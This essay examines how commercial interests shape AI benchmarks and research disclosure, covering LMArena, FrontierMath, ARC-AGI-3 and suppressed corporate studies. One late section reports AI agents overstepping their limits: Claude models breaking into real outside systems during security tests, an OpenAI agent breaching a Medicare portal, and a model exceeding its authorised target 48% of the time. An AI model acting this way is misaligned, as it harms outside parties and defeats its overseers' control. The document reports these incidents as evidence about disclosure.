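*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note arguing Arena's case, criticises a graph showing a 100-point gain. It says that the auditors drew scores at random from a bell curve and that the result depended entirely on how wide they made it. The preprint's simulation now generates battles and calculates ratings from them, which gives the 50-point gain. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft. The NeurIPS abstract and Singh, Nan and colleagues' conference slides give no figure for this gain, so neither number should be quoted as a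 measured effect.

LMArena estimated that the best of 50 equally good versions, tested privately with 3,000 votes each, would gain about 11 points by luck alone. The best-of-N formula gives a similar result, about 13 points for the best of 27 identical versions when each score has a standard error of 6.3 points.

The auditors' figure of 50 points assumes that the versions differ in quality, as they usually would. If the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner should score about 42 points above the average version, with about 38 of those points coming from a real difference in quality and 4 from luck. Separating the two resolves most of the disagreement, because Arena is right that the luck is small and fades as new votes come in, and the auditors are right that a company can gain far more than 11 points by testing many versions.

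Arena considers most of the gain a benefit, because a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model. But the votes identify the version that Arena's users like best, which may not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had doubts about the leaderboard. He had found Claude 3.5 to be one of the strongest models for everyday use, although it ranked much lower there. That is one person's experience, but Meta's customised Maverick raised the same question.

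The gain is also unfair if competitors don't know that they can test several versions. LMArena replied that any developer could do so, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere since January 2025. The auditors had entered several of those nine for their experiments. LMArena also promised to "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear.

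### What Arena changed

Arena adopted some of the auditors' recommendations. By mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* disclosed that developers could test several versions before release and included a promise to publish a list of retired models. The current rules are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| The auditors' recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Stop developers from withdrawing scores | They can withdraw unreleased models and receive the results privately, but cannot stop the test of a public model |
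| Set a limit on private versions | No fixed number, only the capacity of Arena's system |
| Publish how many versions a company tested | Not required |
| Set clear rules for retiring models | There is a public list, but Arena keeps wide discretion |
| Give more battles to models with uncertain ratings | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |

When a developer releases a model it has tested anonymously, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy does not specify how many, though LMArena originally proposed 2,000. If a model had gained 13 points by luck over 3,000 private votes, about 8 of those points would remain after Arena combined those votes with 2,000 new ones. None would remain if Arena counted only the new votes.

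Another rule addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

Arena's policy still lets a company test 27 versions and reveal one, and readers cannot find out how many it tested. Arena has also weakened its promise about data. In its mid-2025 policy, Arena said that from July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce it. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, promises only "a fraction of the data", as does the current version. Arena may publish more than this, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to release all the votes.

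### The leaderboard's customers

Arena was a university project when most of the battles in the audit took place. It became a company in April 2025, the month the audit appeared. A month later it raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation, according to Wiggers's *LM Arena, the organization behind popular AI leaderboards, lands $100M* (2025). In January 2026 the company announced that it had raised another $150 million. The announcement gave no valuation, but TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* put it at $1.7 billion.

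In September 2025 Arena began selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, giving them detailed analyses of how their models perform with its users. Annualised revenue from this service rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). The second figure comes originally from *$100M in eight months* by Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, who credited the site's visitors with helping to sustain "a free and independent platform".

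"Annualised" means that Arena scaled up a recent period's revenue to a full year, so it had not necessarily earned $100 million. Customers pay for what they use and could buy much less the next month. The research firm Sacra infers from the rapid growth that most of the early revenue came from a few large customers, including leading AI laboratories. If so, losing one could hurt Arena's revenue. Sacra estimates that a competitor, Design Arena, reached revenue of $60 million a year in July 2026, also mainly from contracts with this kind of customer.

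This resembles the issuer-pays arrangement in credit ratings, but Arena's scores come from votes by members of the public who don't know which models they are comparing. Arena would have to interfere with the votes or the calculation to sell a better rating, and there is no public evidence that it has done so.

Payment is more likely to affect ratings through the information it buys than through favouritism by Arena. A laboratory that pays to learn why users prefer a competitor's answers can train its next model to please them, and its rating will rise. Companies that cannot afford the service will fall behind on the leaderboard even if their models are just as useful.

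Arena also has to make many technical decisions that affect models' rankings. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new kind of battle that starts in the middle of a conversation. These votes favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had given the earlier answers. Arena corrected for both biases and explained how in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In October it changed how another leaderboard scores models' errors in running computer commands, which changed many models' rankings.

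Arena's changelog and its public ranking code are useful safeguards. TechCrunch also mentions a principle Arena calls "structural neutrality". Outsiders could check for favouritism by comparing how ratings change when a developer becomes a customer, but they would need the complete votes and the contract dates.

### Choosing which tests to report

Companies have even more freedom in their own announcements, where they choose which benchmarks to report. Luck alone can produce good results, as with the twenty teams testing the hospital model. A company that compares its model with an equally good competitor on 20 benchmarks has an 87% chance of winning at least eight, which is enough to fill a results table with only wins.

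*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of datasets can affect which forecasting method looks best. These methods predict quantities that change over time, such as sales or electricity demand. Most papers in this field test a new method on about four datasets. By choosing four favorable datasets, the team could make 46% of the methods they examined look like the best, and 77% look like one of the best three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%.

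Those percentages show what a dishonest or lucky researcher could do, not how many researchers select datasets on purpose. A company may also have good reasons to leave out a benchmark. Some benchmarks contain errors, some are so easy that every leading model gets nearly full marks, and some are irrelevant to the product. Readers can look for benchmarks that the company reported for its previous model but dropped for the new one. If the new model does worse on those when outsiders run them, selection is a likely explanation.

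Tests of social impact are missing more often than tests of ability. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) searched 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 post-release evaluations for information on matters such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and working conditions. They also interviewed developers. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more broadly and in more depth.

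Outsiders can test a model for bias once it is on sale, but only the developer knows where the training data came from, how much the training cost and who did the content moderation. In interviews, developers said that such disclosures were often a low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. This could explain the missing information even if no one hid a bad result.

### Two true scores on ARC-AGI-3

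A company can also influence a score by choosing how to run the benchmark. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result, but the run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

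A language model can get two different scores on the same game benchmark, and both can be correct, because the benchmark measures the model together with the software it needs to play. This software shows the model the current position, passes on its moves and decides how much of the earlier play it can still see. If the software deletes the model's notes after every move, the model may have to work out the same rule repeatedly. Software that keeps the notes could raise the score without any change to the model.

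The 100% shows that Astra can solve the whole test in favourable conditions, which matters to a customer who can build software around it. The 70.3% is the number to compare with other models' scores on the standard setup. Another of Mowshowitz's articles, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that setup.

Astra is 21 points ahead of Claude if a chart compares Astra's adapted score with Claude's standard one, but almost 9 points behind if both models use the standard setup. The first comparison gives Astra help that Claude did not have. The second may be unfair to Astra if the standard setup suits Claude better. To find out which model is stronger at its best, someone would also have to test Claude on a setup adapted for it, with similar effort and computing power.

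How the engineers adapted the setup also matters. A general improvement, such as a better way of storing notes, should help with new tasks too. If they had adjusted the software until it solved the particular games in the test, the 100% would be weaker evidence of how well it handles other tasks.

The progress is still real. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and leading models scored below 1%. Even the lower result, 70.3%, is a large improvement in eight months, and ARC Prize made both results available. The headline "OpenAI model solves ARC-AGI-3" would be true but incomplete. A better one would be "GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a custom setup, 70% with the standard one", and any chart that ranks the model against others should use the 70.3%.

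## Case reports from inside companies and their contracts

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores, so anyone could see how much the custom setup had raised the result. In other cases, the public learned only from a contract, a leaked document or a departing employee that a company had paid for a test or held back a result. These cases show in detail how commercial interests can affect research. But many rest on one side's account, so it matters which parts are supported by documents.

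### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies the progress of AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days to solve, and the leading models solved no more than 2% of the full set. The problems were new and unpublished, so the answers could not have been in a model's training data.

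On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in Epoch's math benchmark. The same day, Epoch added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. Epoch had signed an agreement not to reveal OpenAI's funding until then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

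The details came out in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained online that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them all, and had access to the solutions except those for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems or name OpenAI as the sponsor. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement.

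Epoch acknowledges that its contract left it free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, admits in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it told only those who asked. Contributors who weren't told couldn't decide whether to write problems for a company that could use them to improve its own models, and some might have refused.

OpenAI's access raised the question of whether it had trained o3 on the problems. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally. When Fortune reported on the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025), OpenAI had not answered a question about it. The headline quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, on how OpenAI had presented o3. OpenAI's side later denied using FrontierMath data to guide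 the development of o3 at all. Epoch's account doesn't contradict the denial, but outsiders can't check it.

A company that promised not to train on the test problems could still use them to choose between versions of a model or to decide how long the model should work on each problem. If it tries many versions and keeps the best, part of that version's score will be luck, as in best-of-N reporting.

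The 50 problems with secret solutions were meant to catch this. A model that solves 25% of the other 250 should solve about 12 of the 50. If it solved only five, the company's access would be a likely explanation, because luck alone would produce a score that low less than 1% of the time. But this check did not exist when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the reserved problems.

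### Why o3 scored lower in April

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the version of o3 OpenAI had released to the public scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Luck alone would very rarely produce a 15-point gap on sets of this size, but several other things had changed.

One was the set of problems, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists as 180 for OpenAI's test and 290 for its own. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the new set kept all the old problems except up to ten that Epoch had made public, a model that solved the same problems as before and failed every new one would score between 12% and 16%. The new problems could therefore explain much of the drop but probably not all of it.

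Epoch also suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing power or better software around the model. The model itself was also different. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that ARC Prize, whose reasoning test OpenAI does not own, also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December version. This supports OpenAI's explanation, because access to FrontierMath could not have raised a score on ARC Prize's test.

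So the 25.2% may well have been a correct score for a model that OpenAI never released to customers. It was still weak evidence when OpenAI published it, because the company had run the test itself, on problems it owned, with a model nobody else could use.

Models have since far surpassed both scores.

| Date | Model | Problems | Who ran the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, before release | 180 from the original set | OpenAI | 25.2% |
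| April 2025 | o3, as released | 290 from the original set | Epoch | About 10% |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Tiers 1–3, corrected | Epoch | 87% |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Tier 4, corrected | Epoch | About 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Tier 4, corrected | Epoch | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4, corrected | OpenAI | 98% |

Tiers 1–3 are the original benchmark, and Tier 4 is a harder set that OpenAI also commissioned. The June scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the September score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic had no access to the private problems, yet its model beat OpenAI's by 13 points on Tier 4. This suggests that having a better model helps more than having exclusive access, but it doesn't show how OpenAI used the problems in 2024.

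"Corrected" refers to a June 2026 revision in which Epoch AI fixed or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%), according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The early scores therefore came from a faulty test, but the faults probably did not inflate o3's score, since a model usually loses points for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. A sponsor with access to the answers can improve a benchmark as well as exploit it. OpenAI was the first to notice that the benchmark contained more errors than expected, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

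### What Epoch changed

Besiroglu apologised, saying that Epoch "should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent" from the start. Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. In June 2025 it also committed to owning any future benchmarks, giving AI companies equal access to them and naming the funders at release. Tier 4 was already under way, so OpenAI kept its privileged access to that set. Epoch now states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

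In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI paid Epoch to test its model Grok 4. Epoch says it signed no non-disclosure agreement and publishes all results. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4. Epoch published that score and disclosed both the payment and the technical errors that may have lowered the result. Under the new terms, readers could at least take the payment into account, though one unflattering result for a paying client doesn't prove that Epoch is independent.

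### Scores that moved on launch day

Outsiders can sometimes document a change without an insider's help. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September. One score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published announcement.

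OpenAI replied that it always verifies results before publication, so changes between the draft and the final version are normal. This explains the ARC-AGI-3 score but not a competitor's score that changed twice after publication. However, the score of OpenAI's own older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell that day and returned to its original level the next, so the edits did not hurt only a competitor. Hurried corrections are at least as likely an explanation as an attempt to mislead. A dated list of corrections would have let readers judge for themselves.

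### Google's disputes over papers

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

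"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was still under review at a conference when Timnit Gebru, one of its authors, left Google in December 2020, and it came out the following March. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mistakenly describe it as already published when they write that Google fired her for refusing to retract it. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted the paper for internal approval one day before the deadline, though the company required two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more energy-efficient.

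Both sides agree that Google wanted the paper withdrawn but disagree about why. Referees often make criticisms like Dean's, and authors normally respond by revising the paper. Google's demand for withdrawal is harder to explain by concerns about quality alone, but a rushed review and a bad working relationship could also have led to it.

Later that month, Reuters reported on internal documents in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics, and in at least three cases had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The headline quotes a manager's comments on a paper about systems that recommend content. The manager added that the authors need not hide the real challenges. This evidence is unusually direct because it shows the company trying to change the wording of research, not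 only deciding whether to publish it.

The evidence for stricter vetting at Google DeepMind, reported in April 2025, is weaker because it rests on what scientists told the Financial Times. A person close to DeepMind responded to the claim that the company had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models by saying that it doesn't block such papers and routinely publishes them once the affected firm has had a chance to fix the problem.

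### Meta's research on young users

The most extensive documents come from Meta. They concern social media and virtual reality, not AI models, but the company had the same kind of control over its researchers' findings. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research that included evidence of Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. Meta, then called Facebook, said press reports had misrepresented the findings.

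The documents prove that the research existed and that Meta had not published it, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm Instagram does. A survey that asks teenagers how an app makes them feel can't separate the app's effect from everything else in their lives. Meta's researchers would have needed an experiment to do that. But a company that thinks its surveys are being misread can publish them along with the methods.

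Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a more serious allegation. In 2025 four current or former Meta employees alleged that the company had deleted or edited evidence of harm to children who used its virtual reality products, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about these children. The employees gave the US Congress supporting documents, which show that staff had worried since 2017 about children lying about their age to use products designed for older people. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

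Privacy is a concern here, because collecting data about young children without their parents' consent can break the law. But a researcher could have deleted names and ages and still kept a count of the children who reported harassment. Knowing whether Meta kept such counts would help settle whether privacy was the reason.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry as much about the advice not to collect data as about the deletions. The advice is also harder to detect. Somebody can leak a study that a company hides, but if the company's lawyers discourage the study, there is no report to leak and the company can truthfully say that it has no evidence of harm.

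### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) cites a Wired report from that December that his internal farewell message described a tension between rigorous research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague had also left the team. Anonymous sources told Wired that the company had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms, such as lost jobs, and preferred positive findings. One such finding was that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

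OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded the team's work since hiring its first chief economist. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company should not avoid hard subjects. But because it also puts AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes."

Kwon's message can mean that researchers should propose solutions along with problems, which is reasonable advice. It can also mean that a paper about lost jobs must wait until OpenAI has something reassuring to say about them. A finished study that OpenAI refused to publish would decide between the two readings, but eWeek doesn't identify one. The claim about advocacy therefore rests on a named insider's judgement of how the team worked, while the claim about withheld findings rests on anonymous sources.

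Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made a related complaint that supports Cunningham's. When he left in October 2024, Brundage said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Cunningham now works for METR, which tests developers' models, according to Gizmodo. His move there from a developer is relevant context, but it doesn't make his account less credible.

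### A safety lead who resigned

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has resigned from the company (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He repeated in an interview that the company's culture was broken (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). His criticism was about pace and culture, not suppressed research. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

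He objects to OpenAI's trial-and-error approach, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". In the passages it quotes, he does not accuse OpenAI of removing bad results from the reports.

His account still matters for evaluation because commercial pressure to launch quickly can bias the evidence even if no one hides a result. If staff have two weeks to test a model that needs two months of testing, they will miss problems, and their report can be honest but too favourable.

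### Publishing bad news about oneself

Companies do publish some embarrassing results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by using websites and running programs.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

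A company that hopes to sell agents to banks and hospitals loses something by publishing reports like these, so they are good evidence that developers don't hide everything bad. They are weaker evidence that developers publish most of it, because a company that expects an outside victim to discover and announce a break-in has little to lose by disclosing it first. Publishing a failure that only the company's own staff could have known about would be a better sign of candour.

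Disclosures can also come late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A list that counts this incident as disclosed would omit the three months in which the government could not respond.

Disclosing an older product's flaws can help a company sell its replacement. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its deployment safeguards, had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. The figure for Astra was 0%. The disclosure about Sol is useful, but it also made Astra look better in an announcement advertising it. OpenAI built the test in response to a recent incident, so it may not have had the figure when Sol went on sale.

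Warnings about AI in general are even harder to classify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly said that AI could automate large parts of office work, while OpenAI has been accused of playing down such effects. eWeek presented this as a contrast between the two companies, but David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it. A warning about lost jobs also implies to investors that the product can do the work of many employees, though neither motive would make the warning false.

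### Secrecy, security and suppression

The contract kept the FrontierMath problems private for a good reason. If Epoch had published them, developers could have trained on them and the test would have become useless. The contract also kept the sponsor's name secret, but that restriction did nothing to protect the problems and mainly spared OpenAI awkward questions.

It helps to ask whether the company could have released the result without the sensitive part. Suppose the hospital-notes company finds that its model omits drug allergies in 3% of summaries. It can publish that figure and keep the model's design secret. A claim that competitors would benefit from the figure is weak, because they can't build a better model from an error rate. A description of how the engineers fixed the problem would be more useful to them, and delaying that part by six months would be ordinary commercial secrecy.

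By this test, DeepMind's reported embargo on "strategic" papers is mostly commercial secrecy. Holding back comparisons in which Google's models did worse, as DeepMind's scientists alleged it did, would be suppression. Security research is harder to judge because criminals can use the published findings. If a paper shows how to make a chatbot reveal private data, it is sensible to delay publication until the developer fixes the fault, but any further delay needs another justification.

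Outsiders sometimes can't apply the test because they can't see the evidence. Anthropic said that the evidence it removed from METR's public report in November 2026 could have helped other developers move faster. That is plausible for details of how AI speeds up research, but readers have to trust the company or the evaluator that it is true.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

FrontierMath shows that a company can own a benchmark, use it to advertise a model and keep its role secret under a contract. One well-documented case is enough to prove that this can happen, however many other benchmarks are run honestly.

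But the number of known cases is a poor guide to how often companies withhold results, because nobody outside the companies knows what fraction of withheld studies leak or how many studies companies run in total. Suppose the press has learned of five withheld studies. If half of all withheld studies leak, companies have withheld about ten; if one in a hundred leaks, about 500. Those 500 would be half of all internal research if companies had run 1,000 studies, and 1% if they had run 50,000.

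Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the known leaks probably point to a much larger volume of suppressed research. They may be right, since employees who leak documents risk their jobs and possibly a lawsuit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also conclude that technology companies "routinely" detect harm and choose not to disclose it, but a handful of cases, mostly from Meta, can't show how often this happens.

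The cases are also unrepresentative in other ways. Employees with a grievance are more likely to talk to reporters than satisfied ones. Reporters are also more interested in Google or OpenAI than in a small company that sells software to hospitals, so a small company's clean record may only mean that nobody has looked. And a famous case can seem like many because people keep retelling it.

Good news about AI has the same problem. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao observed that companies announce the open problems their systems solve but not the ones they fail to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". To count failures as well, they chose 68 open problems in advance, gave five AI models the same budget of $300 per problem and reported every result. GPT-6 Astra solved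 two problems and the other four models solved none.

An equivalent count of suppressed research would start from a complete list of a company's internal studies, including cancelled ones, and check which the company published. Only the company has such a list, so the count would require the company's cooperation or an order from a court or regulator.

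## Studies of media coverage and online attention

Outsiders rarely see a company's unpublished studies, but press releases, news stories and social media posts are public. Researchers can collect hundreds of them, compare them with the papers they describe, and look for the step where a claim becomes stronger than the evidence supports. They can also measure what authors gain from the attention.

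### From paper to press release to newspaper

The best-known work of this kind concerns health research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the peer-reviewed papers behind them and 668 related news stories. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the comparison with releases from 2014 and 2015. Both teams measured exaggeration against the paper and looked for three kinds: advice that went beyond the paper's, causal claims that were too strong, and conclusions about people from studies that did not involve people.

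Suppose a paper reports that people who drink more coffee have fewer strokes, and a newspaper says that coffee prevents strokes. If the university's press release also says that coffee prevents strokes, the university introduced the exaggeration; otherwise, the newspaper did.

Bratton and colleagues note that the 2014 study found a strong association between exaggeration in the news and exaggeration in the press release. This doesn't prove that reporters copied it, because a topic like coffee may tempt press officers and reporters to exaggerate independently. But copying is the more likely explanation. According to *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, science journalists have to write more in less time and routinely use material from press releases, often without enough checking. Much of the exaggeration in health news therefore probably starts with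 institutions that have no product to sell.

The 2014 study also found that exaggerated press releases did not appear to attract more news. If that is right, press officers who overstate results sacrifice accuracy without gaining coverage. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer exaggerated causal claims after the 2014 study than before it, although a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the study caused the drop.

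This method is harder to use on AI because companies often announce results without a peer-reviewed paper to compare the announcement with. Where there is a paper, the method treats it as correct, so a news story that faithfully repeats a hundredfold speed-up over a weak baseline would count as accurate.

### Whose products make the news

Content analyses of AI news usually count topics and sources rather than exaggerations. An early example is *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK news outlets, counting some features of the articles and interpreting others by close reading.

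The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60% of the articles studied were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Of the distinct sources identified, 33% came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. A close reading suggested that outlets often repeated companies' self-interested claims and presented AI as able to solve nearly any problem.

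The 60% figure measures who sets the agenda, not who gets favourable coverage, since a scathing article about a new chatbot still counts as an article about an industry product. The 33% could understate companies' presence, because counting distinct sources gives a chief executive quoted in forty articles the same weight as a professor quoted once. The study also has no similar counts for other technologies, so readers can't tell from it whether AI coverage was unusual. Most news about cars, for example, presumably concerns car makers' products too.

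The study also predates ChatGPT. Political, legal and financial reporters, who have different sources, have since begun covering AI, so the 2018 percentages may no longer hold. Complaints about uncritical coverage have continued. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) writes that mathematicians worry about claims that industry publicity amplifies and the mass media repeat uncritically, though this is a mathematician's impression rather than a count.

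### Two accounts on X

Researchers also compete for one another's attention, with citations as the usual measure of success. *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) uses data from December 2018 to October 2023 to study two people, known on X as AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who post links to new AI papers for a large audience. Half of the papers they shared had been on arXiv for less than a day.

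Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for a control group. Papers that Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12 for controls.

The team matched each shared paper with a control that neither account had shared. The two papers had to come from the same venue and year, and to fall into the same bands for number of authors and for the citation records of the first author and the most prominent author. Among the papers that met these criteria, a program picked the one with the most similar title and abstract. The team excluded about a quarter of the shared papers because they lacked the necessary data or a suitable match.

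Shared papers might have done well anyway, because people who pick papers professionally or for an online following should be good at spotting the ones that will matter. Weissburg and colleagues checked this by comparing conference reviewers' scores, which they could find for 939 of 7,222 pairs of shared and unshared papers (13%). The two groups had similar scores.

They then used the scores to correct for hidden differences in quality. Suppose 60% of shared papers have above-average citations, compared with 41% of controls, a gap of 19 points. If 54% of shared papers and 50% of controls have above-average review scores, 4 points of the gap might reflect quality, which leaves 15 for the effect of sharing. In the real data, the correction reduced the estimated effect but did not eliminate it.

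This works only if whatever attracts AK to a paper affects reviewers and citing authors equally, which is doubtful. Leading AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but anyone on X can see that a paper comes from a famous laboratory. If a laboratory's fame attracts both AK and citations, review scores won't reflect it. The team could not control for institution because many affiliations were missing or inconsistent. The matching also did not account for whether the control paper had appeared as a preprint, which would have given it more time to collect citations.

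Weissburg and colleagues cite two randomised trials in other fields that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. An effect is still plausible for posts by AK and Komatsuzaki, because they have far more followers than the accounts in earlier studies and AI researchers depend more on X. The two men could test this by listing 400 papers they would like to share, posting a randomly chosen half and comparing the two groups' citations two years later.

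For now, the study is good evidence that two individuals' choices predict which papers AI researchers cite, but weaker evidence that those choices cause the citations. If they do, a company could gain more from one post than from a favourable review. Among studies of social media, those with industry ties get about twice as much attention as others, and early sharing may be one reason.

### The paper that MIT disowned

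In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint about an AI tool at an unnamed US company with more than 1,000 researchers. The preprint reported that the tool had led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. It also reported that the scientists enjoyed their work less.

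Futurism reported that The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* adds that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it. The prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor had praised it.

Acemoglu and Autor later developed doubts and reported them to MIT, which carried out a confidential review in early February 2025. MIT announced this publicly on 16 May in *Assuring an accurate research record*, which includes a statement by the two economists that they have "no confidence" in the source, reliability or validity of the data. MIT also asked arXiv to take the preprint down. Slashdot quotes MIT's explanation that the paper was influencing discussions and forecasts about AI and science even though no journal had published it. Student privacy law prevents MIT from disclosing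 what the review found, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong with the data.

The usual warning signs would not have helped a reader here. The paper came from a university student, not a company with a tool to sell, so asking about industry money would probably have turned up nothing. A content analysis would also have found the coverage faithful to the paper, since "44% more materials" was what the paper reported. The missing check was on the data, which came from a company that readers could not identify. A newspaper editor could have asked whether anyone other than the author had confirmed that the experiment took place.

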